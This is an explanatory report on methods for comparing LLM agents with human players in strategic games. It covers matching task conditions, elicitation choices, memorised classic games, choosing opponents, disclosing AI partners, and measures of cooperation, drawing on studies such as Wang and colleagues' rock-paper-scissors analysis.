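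A recent study of rock-paper-scissors shows how hard this is even in a very simple game. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Caroline Wang and three colleagues at Google had four LLMs play against 15 simple bots. The human data, 129,087 choices by 411 people, came from *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), in which Brockbank and Vul had people play the same bots in games of 300 rounds. Each model played 20 games against each bot, a total of 90,000 rounds per model.

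### What to match

Wang and colleagues based their prompt on the instructions that people had read, but the two versions of the task still differed.

| Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Rules of the game | The same rules, plus a request to consider the opponent's strategy |
| Payoffs | 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss | Win, tie or loss, with no points in the published prompt |
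| Information | Same opponent throughout, strategy undisclosed | An opponent, strategy undisclosed |
| Record of past rounds | The last round and a running score | Every earlier round, in every prompt |
| Feedback | Both moves and the result | Both moves and the result |
| Time | Ten seconds a move | No stated limit, default reasoning setting |
| Channel | Clicking on a card | Typing a set phrase |
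| Number of rounds | 300, announced in advance | 300, announced in advance |

The agent should get the same instructions as people, changed only where they mention a mouse or a screen. Even small additions matter. For example, asking a model to consider its opponent's strategy can raise its score a great deal, as an experiment described below shows. Such a request should go to both people and the agent, or to neither.

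People and AI agents need to have the same payoffs, including any rule for converting points into money. The missing points probably made little difference in rock-paper-scissors, because the move most likely to beat a predictable bot also has the highest expected score. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs to know the payoffs to know what game it is playing.

Information includes anything else a player knows before choosing, such as the opponent's payoffs and whether the opponent is a person or a program. If the instructions are vague, people and agents may make different assumptions. After the game, Brockbank and Vul asked participants how strongly they agreed that their opponent was a real person, and a researcher can ask the agent the same question.

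The record of past rounds is the most serious mismatch in the table. People saw only the result of the round they had just played and had to remember the rest. By the last round, the models had a written list of 299 earlier results. Finding a bot's pattern means comparing its moves across many rounds, so the list helps considerably.

The people and the AI agents received well-matched feedback here, but feedback is easy to mismatch in a group game. People can tell who is holding back only if they see each member's contribution, not just the total.

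People took an average of 691 seconds to play the whole game, or about 2.3 seconds a round, including the time they spent looking at results. A model's running time depends largely on the hardware, so it is more useful to report how much reasoning the model does before it answers and to check whether its score changes when it reasons less.

When a game lets players exchange messages, people and AI agents need the same turn order and the same limits on the number and length of messages. In a two-minute chat, an LLM can write several paragraphs in the time a person takes to type a sentence. The communication channel hardly matters in games without messages, such as rock-paper-scissors.

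Finally, people and agents should play the same number of rounds and have the same information about when the game will end. The length of the game determines how much players can learn and can change the gap between people and an agent, as it did in this study.

### Money, fatigue and memory

Researchers can pay people but cannot give an agent a reason to want money. This difference did not affect the rock-paper-scissors comparison, because the human players were students who received course credit regardless of their score. When an experiment pays people a bonus, researchers can give the agent a goal instead. For example, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* told each model to maximise its payoff over 100 rounds. But a model given that goal may defect simply because it is following instructions, whereas people playing for a bonus are still free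 to care about their partner. Researchers should therefore report what a point was worth to people and exactly what goal they gave the agent, and should also run the agent without that goal.

People get tired or bored over 300 rounds. The models made each move in a separate query, so they could not tire, but the record they had to read grew with every round. Reporting scores for successive blocks of rounds shows whether the people or the models got worse as the game went on.

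Task design can only partly equalise memory between people and AI agents. A researcher can show people the full record of play, but they still have to search it by eye, while an LLM processes the whole text each time it moves. The best remedy is to run the agent twice, once with the full record and once with only what people had on their screens. The difference between its two scores is an estimate of how much the full record helps it.

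Researchers should report any remaining differences between the human and AI conditions beside the results, and note which side each probably favours. In the rock-paper-scissors study, the record, the extra time and the absence of boredom all probably favoured the models.

### How people and models did against the bots

Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat their own last move. The other eight kept count of their opponent's habits, predicted the next move and played whatever would beat it. The equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, which wins a third of rounds on average against anyone. A player who works out one of the fixed rules can win about 90% of rounds against that bot.

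Brockbank and Vul found that people won 59 to 67% of rounds against the four simplest fixed bots, which based each move on a single earlier move. People won only about 40% against the next two bots, whose moves also depended on who had won the last round, and did no better than chance against the most complex bot.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people overall. Their lead was especially clear against the two bots of medium difficulty, but, like people, they failed to beat the most complex fixed bot. They also did better than people against every bot that adapted to its opponent. The two hardest of these bots exploited people, who won less than a third of rounds, while the three models stayed slightly above a third. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it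 could not interpret the growing record of the game.

Much of the three stronger models' advantage came from finding the patterns in the fixed bots' play much sooner than people did. People's win rates eventually reached a similar level, so the gap would probably have been smaller in a game of several thousand rounds. The results are good evidence that these models, with a full written record, pick up a simple opponent's habits faster than students who have to rely on memory.

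### Readable models of each player

Win rates don't show how a player chooses its moves. To find out, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which an LLM writes programs and repeatedly improves them. They ran it separately on the human data and on each model's data.

Every program in the search takes the latest moves and result, updates its internal counts, and gives a probability for each of the player's possible next moves. The search starts from a program that gives each move a probability of one third. An LLM (Gemini 2.5 Flash) then receives a program, its score and some earlier attempts, and proposes changes. An optimiser fits the new program's numerical settings to some of the games and scores it on other games by the probability it gives to the moves the player made. The search also favours code that is easy to read, which it measures by counting the operators and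 variables.

The result is a set of programs that trade accuracy against simplicity. From these, Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one whose accuracy was close to the best:

$$\text{chosen program} = \arg\max_{\phi}\,\{\,s(\phi) : \ell(\phi) > \ell_{\max} - 0.005\,\}.$$

Here $s$ is a program's simplicity, $\ell$ is the probability it typically assigns to the player's actual moves, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest $\ell$ of any program. Random play has an $\ell$ of 0.333, while the program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. The most accurate programs predicted every player's moves better than a standard economic model of learning, and at least as well as a neural network.

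All the chosen programs track the opponent and learn which of their own moves have worked well. They differ mainly in how much they track.

| Player | What the program counts | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows the opponent's previous move | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous two moves | 27 |

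A bot that cycles from rock to paper to scissors plays each move about equally often, so three overall counts don't help predict its next move, but nine counts of which move follows which soon show that paper nearly always follows rock. People beat such bots, and the human program can account for this because its other part stores how well each of its own moves has worked after each combination of previous moves. This is a slower way to learn, because there are nine combinations and the program learns only from the move it made. The programs for all four LLMs also learn from what their other moves would have scored. Both differences would help to explain why people took longer to learn the pattern.

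None of the programs accounts for an opponent that is also tracking it. They are all level 1 in level-k terms, meaning they reason only one step about the opponent. This fits the low win rates that both people and models had against the adaptive bots.

An LLM is a poor substitute for a human participant in this game. The programs for GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models predicted one another's play well, but they predicted people's play less accurately than the human program did. The human program was also worse than the LLMs' own programs at predicting the LLMs.

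Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses about how each player chooses, because a program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* models the same human data with an LLM-based agent that forms and tests explicit theories about its opponent. If these two different approaches gave the same account of what people track, the evidence for it would be stronger than from either alone.

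The human program also describes an average player, because most participants played only one game, too little to fit a program to each of them. Wang and colleagues expect that experts would track more. Averaging may partly explain why the human program is so simple. If some people track one pattern and some another, a single program fitted to everyone may capture neither. The missing record of past rounds may also contribute, because people who have to remember those rounds can keep fewer counts.

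### An earlier result that seems to disagree

In 2023, LLMs looked much weaker at this game. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games against opponents with simple patterns. GPT-4 took about three rounds to work out that an opponent always played the same move, and it improved against opponents that cycled through moves. It had only a slight advantage over opponents that copied or countered its last move, and none over one that favoured a particular move 70% of the time. Fan and colleagues concluded that LLMs fall short of people.

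The GPT-4 study had no human players, so its claim that people find patterns such as copying or countering a player's last move easy was untested. The Brockbank and Vul data partly support the claim, since two of the bots that people beat most easily used these patterns. But people had 300 rounds to learn them. The fair comparison for GPT-4 is people's performance in their first ten rounds, which anyone could calculate from the public data.

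Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to progress between generations of models. This is probably right, though the length of the game and the prompts also changed. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It tested six leading LLMs on rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, with the same protocols, payoffs and instructions used for people. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did well when analysis alone could identify the best move but struggled to adapt to their opponents. Running old and new models through one protocol would show whether newer models explain the difference.

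### Choices on the AI side

Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and settings that researchers use to get a decision from an agent. Changing the prompt can reverse a result. In another experiment by Fan and colleagues, GPT-4 played a two-player game in which one of the opponent's two actions always paid the opponent more, so the opponent's choice was easy to predict. Across four versions of the game, GPT-4 chose its best action in at most 10% of trials when the researchers only asked it to choose, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. When they asked it to predict the opponent's action first, it predicted correctly in at least 95% of trials and then chose correctly in 60 to 75%. When they told it what the opponent would do, it chose correctly in every trial.

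The model and the payoffs stayed the same, so a report that gave only one of these figures could make GPT-4 look either hopeless or perfect. GPT-4 is long out of date, but asking for predictions also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash in the inspection game that Sohail and colleagues ran. If the human participants did not have to make predictions, asking the agent directly for its choice gives it the same task. A researcher who wants to know the best an agent can do should report its score with predictions separately, and ideally ask people for predictions too.

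The amount of reasoning matters for the same reason. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) compared three reasoning models with three standard ones. Before the guessing game, they tested each model on the rules and on the best response to given guesses, asking each question 25 times. All six models passed, but the reasoning models still thought at least one or two steps further ahead on average, so a failure to understand the rules can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used each model's default reasoning setting. The models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to write out reasoning, so their high cooperation rates describe the models under that restriction.

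Temperature controls how random an LLM's output is. If the model gives each possible next word a score $z_i$, the probability of choosing word $i$ at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The spread of a model's choices depends partly on the temperature setting, which weakens any claim that the spread resembles people's. If two actions have scores that differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. The depth of the model's reasoning seems less sensitive to temperature. Kader and Lee found little effect when they varied the temperature between 0.25 and 0.75.

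Wording can change behaviour even when the payoffs stay fixed. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two prompts for the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma. One names the game and offers the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with describing it as business. This average over three models and four games is rough because it comes from reconstructed published rates, not new runs. But when Sobotka and colleagues repeated some of their abstract games as decisions by a company's chief executive, the gaps they had found in the models' reasoning remained.

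A persona is a character or set of preferences that the prompt assigns to the agent. Assigning one makes sense when the agent represents a particular group, but it changes what the experiment measures. Fan and colleagues gave models preferences such as fairness, self-interest or altruism, then asked them to choose how to divide money. GPT-4 followed the assigned preference almost every time, while GPT-3 followed the altruistic one in only one of 30 trials. These figures measure how well the models follow instructions, not how generous they are without an assigned preference.

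Researchers also have to decide how an agent keeps notes and which tools it can use. An agent with a code interpreter can count a bot's moves exactly, which is fair when testing a product that includes the tool but not when comparing the agent with people who have no pencil and paper. The names of the actions can also matter. GPT-3 was biased towards an action called U over one called V, so Fan and colleagues ran each game again with the names swapped.

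Researchers should start with the wording and conditions of the human study, then change one thing at a time. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out such a design for the prisoner's dilemma, varying the persona, the framing and the format of the agent's memory separately, with 30 runs per condition. Researchers should fix the main prompt before they compare the agent with people, because refining a prompt until the results match human data guarantees a match. They should also publish the full prompt, the exact model version, the dates and the settings. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) offers a common standard for such reports.

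### Famous games and memorised answers

An LLM's training data probably includes the classic games and their usual human results, so behaviour that looks like reasoning or human nature may be recall. The rock-paper-scissors results are hard to explain as recall, because the textbook advice to play at random would have won a third of rounds, and the models had to infer each bot's rule from its moves. But Brockbank and Vul's bots and data are public, so training may have taught the models what kinds of rule to look for.

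Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, responded to a study in which pairs of LLMs earned points for choosing the same word, and whole groups gradually settled on one. To test whether models recognised the game, they gave 14 of them the study's description of it and asked each model, ten times, whether the game resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

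This shows that memorisation is possible, but not that it drove the behaviour. A model can work out for itself that it should repeat a choice that has just earned points. People can recognise games too, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to play the equilibrium. Researchers should ask both people and models whether they recognise the game, after the last decision so that the question can't influence play.

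Renaming the actions is the simplest way to make a game less recognisable. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* called them blue and yellow, left out the game's name, and kept the payoffs of a human experiment. This removes the associations of words like "defect", but the payoffs still identify the game. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the words is enough to stop an LLM from recognising the structure. If renaming changes an agent's choices, its original behaviour depended on the words, but if its choices stay the same, the agent may be reasoning or may have recognised the game anyway.

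Changing the payoffs is a stronger test if the change alters the right answer. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by the same number. This is a good way to study the effect of higher stakes, but defection remains the best response, so an agent that has memorised the answer still gets it right. Lowering the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 15 to 8 in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report turns the game into a stag hunt, because cooperating with a cooperator earns 10, which is now more than exploiting one. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $10q$ on average and defecting earns $5 + 3q$, so an agent that expects cooperation more than about 71% of the time should cooperate. An agent that defects because it mistakes the game for a prisoner's dilemma will get this wrong.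 The Barcelona grid includes both versions, so human data for the comparison already exist.

Varying the target fraction in the guessing game, as Kader and Lee did, provides a similar test. At the usual two-thirds, a player who expects others to guess 50 on average should choose about 33. At four-thirds, the same player should choose about 67, and the equilibrium moves from 0 to 100. An agent that still gives a low number is probably repeating an answer it has learned.

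New games give the strongest evidence. Barrie and Törnberg recommend inventing a game that the AI model cannot have seen, though they add that it must also be worth studying as a model of human behaviour. AI models are much less likely to have memorised a solution to a computer-generated game, like those that Zhu and colleagues tested on people, than to a classic game. A new game has no human baseline until someone recruits people to play it, and later models may train on the results once they are public. If researchers keep some of the games unpublished, they can reuse them to test those models.

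## Deciding who plays against whom

In a game, the opponents are part of the task, and changing them can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with various partners. GPT-4 cooperated in every round when its partner was a copy of itself. When its partner was a program that defected in the first round and then always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine.

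A researcher who wants to compare people with agents can choose among four designs.

| Design | Claim it can support | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| People and agents each play the same programs | Who does better against those programs | A different set of programs may reverse the ranking |
| People play with people, and agents with agents | How a group of agents behaves compared with a group of people | Each player is also responding to different partners |
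| People play with an agent and know it is an AI | How the agent will do with people who know what it is | People may react to the label as well as to the agent's play |
| People play with an agent and don't know it is an AI | How people respond to the agent's play | Some people guess, and some agents are easier to spot than others |

### The same programs for everyone

The rock-paper-scissors study used the first design, which is best for claims of competence because everyone faces the same opponents. These opponents are programs, and they can adapt to the player, as in the inspection game, provided they follow the same rule for everyone.

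The weakness is that somebody has to choose the programs. In the game that Akata and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 points and mutual defection gives each 5, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. GPT-4 scored 90 points against the program that defected once, more than a forgiving player would have scored. But suppose the program, after its first defection, copied its partner's previous move. The calculated totals over ten rounds are as follows.

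| Player | Program that defects once, then always cooperates | Program that defects once, then copies its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates until its partner defects, then always defects | 90 | 50 |
| Always cooperates | 72 | 72 |

The unforgiving player wins against the first program and loses against the second, so a study that used only one of them could not show which player is better in general. Researchers should therefore choose several programs before they see how the agent plays, and publish the results for each.

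Researchers can also design a program to behave as people do. Akata and colleagues did this for the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second player 7, and the other option reverses these amounts. People who play repeatedly often alternate between the two options, so the researchers wrote a program that did the same. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that could earn it 10 points, so it matched the program only half the time.

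When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it was correct from the fifth round on, and when they asked it to predict as an outside observer of the same game, it was correct from the third. When they had it make a prediction before each of its own choices, it began to take turns from the fifth round. Other studies have found the same gap between predicting and acting. But GPT-4 is an old model, and these experiments allowed it only a one-word answer. Models that reason before they answer may gain less from being asked to predict first.

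A program that always takes turns is only a rough imitation of a person, because it gives way every second round even to a partner who never does. Most people would presumably stop giving way. Only a game with real people can show how they respond to an agent that won't take turns.

### Human groups and all-AI groups

The second design suits claims about groups. For example, if agents will set prices for most shops in a market, a regulator may want to know whether they keep prices higher than human shopkeepers do. The relevant comparison is then between a market of agents and a market of people.

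The design is much weaker for claims about a single agent. An agent can earn more than people do simply because its partner is a copy of itself, as in the example with cooperation rates of 40% and 70%. First-round choices are the exception, because nobody has seen a partner's move yet. In later rounds, researchers can compare how people and agents respond to the same event, such as a partner's defection, though that event may be rare in one of the groups.

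The makeup of a group of agents also matters. People in a group differ from one another, while an all-AI group often contains copies of one model, which may make it easier for the agents to settle on the same choice. Akata and colleagues had five models play each other as well as copies of themselves, in 1,224 games covering 144 different sets of payoffs. GPT-4 did best, with 85% of the points it could have earned under ideal conditions. This ranks it above four other models of its time, all long since superseded, but the study had no human pairs, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

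### Mixed play with GPT-4

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people, recruited on Prolific, play against GPT-4. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the battle of the sexes. The researchers told participants that their opponent would be either a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. One group faced the ordinary version, and another faced the version that predicted its partner's move before choosing.

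In the battle of the sexes, people matched their partner's choice more often and earned more when they played with the version that made predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with this version, but people's scores hardly changed. People were also more likely to think this version was human.

That last result makes the others harder to interpret. The predictions changed how GPT-4 played, and they may also have changed whom people thought they were playing. Someone who believes the partner is a person may be more willing to take turns. Or people may have decided the partner was human because it took turns. Participants gave their guesses only after each game, so these explanations can't be separated using the data.

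The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can make GPT-4 a better partner. It doesn't show whether people treat GPT-4 differently from a human partner, because no participants played with each other. Testing this would have required a third group, in which pairs of people played with the same instructions.

### How people treat a partner they know is an AI

Studies comparing human and AI partners show that people often treat a partner differently when they know it is an AI. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played with either another person or an AI agent. They trusted the AI but cooperated with it less than with a person. This looks more like willingness to exploit a cooperative partner than fear of being exploited.

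This gap does not appear in every country. In two classic games that offered a choice between self-interest and mutual benefit, participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. The Japanese participants also felt much the same about exploiting a cooperative partner of either kind. A result from one country may therefore not hold in another.

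Part of any gap may come from how the agent plays. Researchers can reduce that part by using a program that imitates people. However, a program that copies how often people cooperate may not copy how they respond to earlier moves, which matters much more in a repeated game.

People may also cooperate less with an AI because nobody benefits from the points it earns, so concern for the partner gives them no reason to cooperate. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this problem in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*. They had an AI take over the partner's decision in several two-player games, so participants' choices still affected another person. The 3,552 participants were still less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and coordinated less well. The lack of a human beneficiary therefore can't fully explain why people usually cooperate less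 with AI.

An agent's behaviour can reduce or remove the gap between how often people cooperate with AI and how often they cooperate with each other. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played with LLM agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as they do with each other, even though these agents occasionally broke their promises. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that promised to cooperate and did, whether the partner was a person or an AI. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that people's cooperation with a learning program depended on whether the program imitated people or maximised profit.

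In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and a bot in a repeated public goods game and labelled the bot as either human or AI. They conclude that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation. This may hold more easily in groups of four, where most of the other players are people whatever the bot's label, so it is weaker evidence about games with a single partner.

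*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) is the clearest exception with a recent model. In the study, 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Some knowingly played with GPT-5.2, while others played with another participant. When players could chat before every round, both players cooperated in 83.2% of rounds with the AI and in 69.0% of rounds between people.

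Those two figures overstate how much better people treated the AI, because joint cooperation depends on both players and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. People's own cooperation rate was only about 8 percentage points higher with the AI, a difference that was borderline significant overall and not significant in the last three games. The significance test for joint cooperation also treated the 54 people in the human group as independent, even though they had played one another, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

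The two groups also differed in location and chat time. Anwar and Georgalos ran the chats with the AI in Lancaster and those between people in Birmingham. They gave people 120 seconds to chat with the AI but 40 seconds to chat with each other, partly because the AI took time to respond. They found no sign that people who could chat cooperated less with the AI than with each other. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds, but the study had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether people would have cooperated more with each other.

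People also seemed to use different strategies with each kind of partner. With another person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, used by an estimated 40%, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. With the AI, an estimated 0% used tit-for-tat and 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% who did so with another person. These estimates are rough, because the two strategies look identical until the partner defects, and GPT-5.2 seldom did. Still, they suggest that two groups can cooperate at similar rates for different reasons, and might react differently to an agent that starts to defect.

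### What people expect an AI to do

People's choices depend on what they expect from an opponent, and their expectations of an AI can be wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player guessing game in which the target was two-thirds of the average. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 when they knew their opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

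Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. Both models (ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2) chose 50. The students' mistake did not affect the result, because any number below 50 would have won. Newer reasoning models think further ahead in this game, so expecting a model to choose 0 might be more accurate today.

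The difference between 29 and 23 may be partly due to practice. Every student played against people first and against the models later, and people tend to choose lower numbers as they think more about the game. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the human version was the first task, the gap fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Half of the students should have played against the models first, to control for practice.

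An AI can affect people's choices without playing. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) ran a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. All the players made their own decisions, and those in the two main conditions could not use AI. In one condition, they knew that no one else could either. In the other, they knew that some group members might consult an AI. Average contributions were 9.53 out of 20 tokens in the first condition and 7.39 in the second, 22% lower.

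The evidence for this drop is modest (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test, with about 80 people in each condition). But effort also fell in a second game, where the researchers had expected it to rise because each player does best by matching the others. Participants felt less close to group members who might use AI. They could not have known what advice the others would get, and the advice varied greatly between models. In the researchers' own trials, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything in 54.

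This affects human baselines as well as mixed play, because participants recruited today may suspect that others are consulting a chatbot. Researchers who collect a new baseline should tell participants whether others may use AI and ask them afterwards what they believed.

Human-human data therefore do not predict how people will treat an agent they know is an AI. People cooperated less with a known AI in the experiments that Deroy and Dvorak and colleagues reported, but about 8 percentage points more in the one by Anwar and Georgalos, so no standard correction exists for the human figures. The difference can substantially lower the agent's score. In the example from the start of this report, the agent earns an average of 5.5 points from people who cooperate 40% of the time. If knowing that the agent was an AI lowered their cooperation to 25%, the agent would average 4.0 points.

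### Disclosing or concealing the AI

When people know that they are playing with an AI, two things differ from play between people: how the partner behaves and what people believe about it. A concealed condition helps to separate them. Let $C_H$ be the rate at which people cooperate with other people, $C_A$ the rate with an agent they take for a person, and $C_D$ the rate with the same agent when they know what it is. Then

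$$C_D - C_H = (C_A - C_H) + (C_D - C_A).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the agent's play and the second is the effect of disclosure. In an invented example, people cooperate 40% of the time with each other, 50% with the concealed agent and 35% with the disclosed agent. The agent's play raises cooperation by 10 points and disclosure lowers it by 15, so the overall difference is −5 points. A study with only a disclosed agent could not separate the two effects.

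The choice also depends on how people will meet the agent. If a company's negotiating agent will introduce itself as an AI, the test should disclose this too, because concealed play would probably overstate or understate the agent's performance. Concealment is useful for finding out why people respond as they do, and for testing agents that will act where nobody knows who is an AI. It works best when players only press buttons, because in a game with long conversations, such as Diplomacy, an agent's style may reveal that it is an AI.

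Concealing whether an opponent is an AI raises an ethical problem, because people agree to take part without knowing something that might have changed their decision. In the study by Akata and colleagues, participants gave informed consent, were told that they might face an artificial agent, and learned afterwards that they always had. The wording was literally true but misleading, because nobody had any chance of playing against a person.

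Atella-Suri and Kube avoided the problem by running a third condition, in which participants were allowed to use AI. They formed groups from the second and third conditions together, so it was true that some members might use AI. This required 80 more participants, but no one received a false message.

A similar solution would work for mixed play. If a researcher recruits 100 people, 50 can play with each other in 25 pairs and 50 can play with the agent. All 100 are told that their partner is equally likely to be a person or an AI. This is true, and the human pairs provide the baseline that Akata and colleagues lacked. Because both groups are told the same thing, differences between them come from the partner's play, including any behaviour that reveals the partner is an AI. The researcher could measure the effect of disclosure by adding a third group that knows it is playing with an AI.

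People who are unsure whether their partner is human may behave differently than they would with a known human, but the evidence is mixed. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, Dvorak and colleagues found that cooperation fell only when the AI's role was disclosed, not when participants were uncertain. But in Atella-Suri and Kube's own experiment, the mere possibility that others were using AI lowered contributions. Studies that need a baseline for ordinary human play can get one by adding some pairs who know that they are both people.

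The consent form should state that some participants will play with an AI and that researchers will reveal which ones afterwards. If the game includes a chat, the form should also warn people not to share personal details, because their messages may go to the company that runs the model. The debriefing should tell each person whether their partner was a human or an AI, explain why the researchers withheld this, and let anyone who objects withdraw their data. It should come after the last decision and the last question about beliefs. If participants are likely to know each other, as students often do, it should preferably wait until all sessions are over.

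Mutzner and colleagues labelled a bot as human. This is the cleanest way to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the bot's behaviour, but it deceives participants. Researchers should do this only when they can't answer their question with a true message and an ethics committee has approved the deception. Participants who learn that they were misled may doubt the instructions in their next experiment, including a true statement that their partner is a person.

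## Measuring cooperation

After choosing the game and the opponents, a researcher has to summarise hundreds of choices in a few numbers. Studies of cooperation mostly use the five measures below, and an agent can match people on one of them while differing on the rest.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | Share of all decisions in which the player cooperates |
| First-round cooperation | Share of games in which the player cooperates before seeing any move by the partner |
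| Response to defection | How often the player cooperates in the round after the partner defects |
| Contribution over time | Average share of their money that players put into the common pot in each round of a public goods game |
| Scaled payoff | Payoff on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates |

If a player averages $\pi$ points a round, the scaled payoff is

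$$\frac{\pi - P}{R - P},$$

where $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation and $P$ the payoff for mutual defection.

### What each measure hides

Suppose four players each play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described at the start of this report, with payoffs of 15, 10, 5 and 0. Each player's partner is a program that defects only in round 5. All four players cooperate in round 1. The table shows the calculated results.

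| Player | Cooperation rate | Choice after the defection | Last round | Own scaled payoff | Pair's scaled payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Tit-for-tat | 90% | Defects | Cooperates | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Defects only in the last round | 90% | Cooperates | Defects | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Never cooperates again after a defection | 50% | Defects | Defects | 1.3 | 0.70 |

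First-round cooperation can't distinguish these players at all. It is still the fairest single number when people and agents have played different partners.

The second and third players have the same cooperation rate, though one punishes a defection and the other ignores it, then exploits the partner when the partner can no longer punish. Response to defection distinguishes those two, but it doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat from the player who never forgives, since both defect in round 6. It also can be measured only when partners defect, and GPT-5.2 seldom defected when it played with people. Using a program that defects on a schedule as the partner gives every player the same number of chances to respond.

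The unforgiving player cooperates least and has the highest payoff, above what mutual cooperation would have earned. One player's scaled payoff therefore measures success, and only the combined payoff of everyone in the game can indicate cooperation. Even the combined payoff may add nothing to the cooperation rates. In this game the pair's score equals the average of the two rates, as it does whenever the two payoffs from one player cooperating and the other defecting sum to $R + P$.

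A group's average contribution doesn't show how much each member contributes. If the average falls from 60% to 30%, every member may have halved their contribution, or half the members may have stopped contributing. The average also doesn't show why contributions fell. People may have learned that they earn more by holding back, or they may be retaliating against others who hold back. Reporting each member's contributions alongside what the others gave in the previous round helps to separate these explanations.

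### How the game changes people's cooperation

The best evidence on how a game's payoffs and length change people's cooperation is *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018), a survey that pools data from many prisoner's dilemma experiments. The figures here are from the survey's 2016 working paper, which covers 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies.

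In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued, so nobody knew which round would be the last. When a game ended, people started a new one, usually with someone else. The table shows estimates of how often they cooperated in the first round of a game, for one set of payoffs.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
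| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The human baseline for cooperation can be anywhere from 20% to 81% with the same payoffs. In people's first game, raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% increases cooperation by only 13 percentage points, but by the fifteenth game the same change increases it by 61 points. Early experiments found a small effect because people played just one repeated game under each condition.

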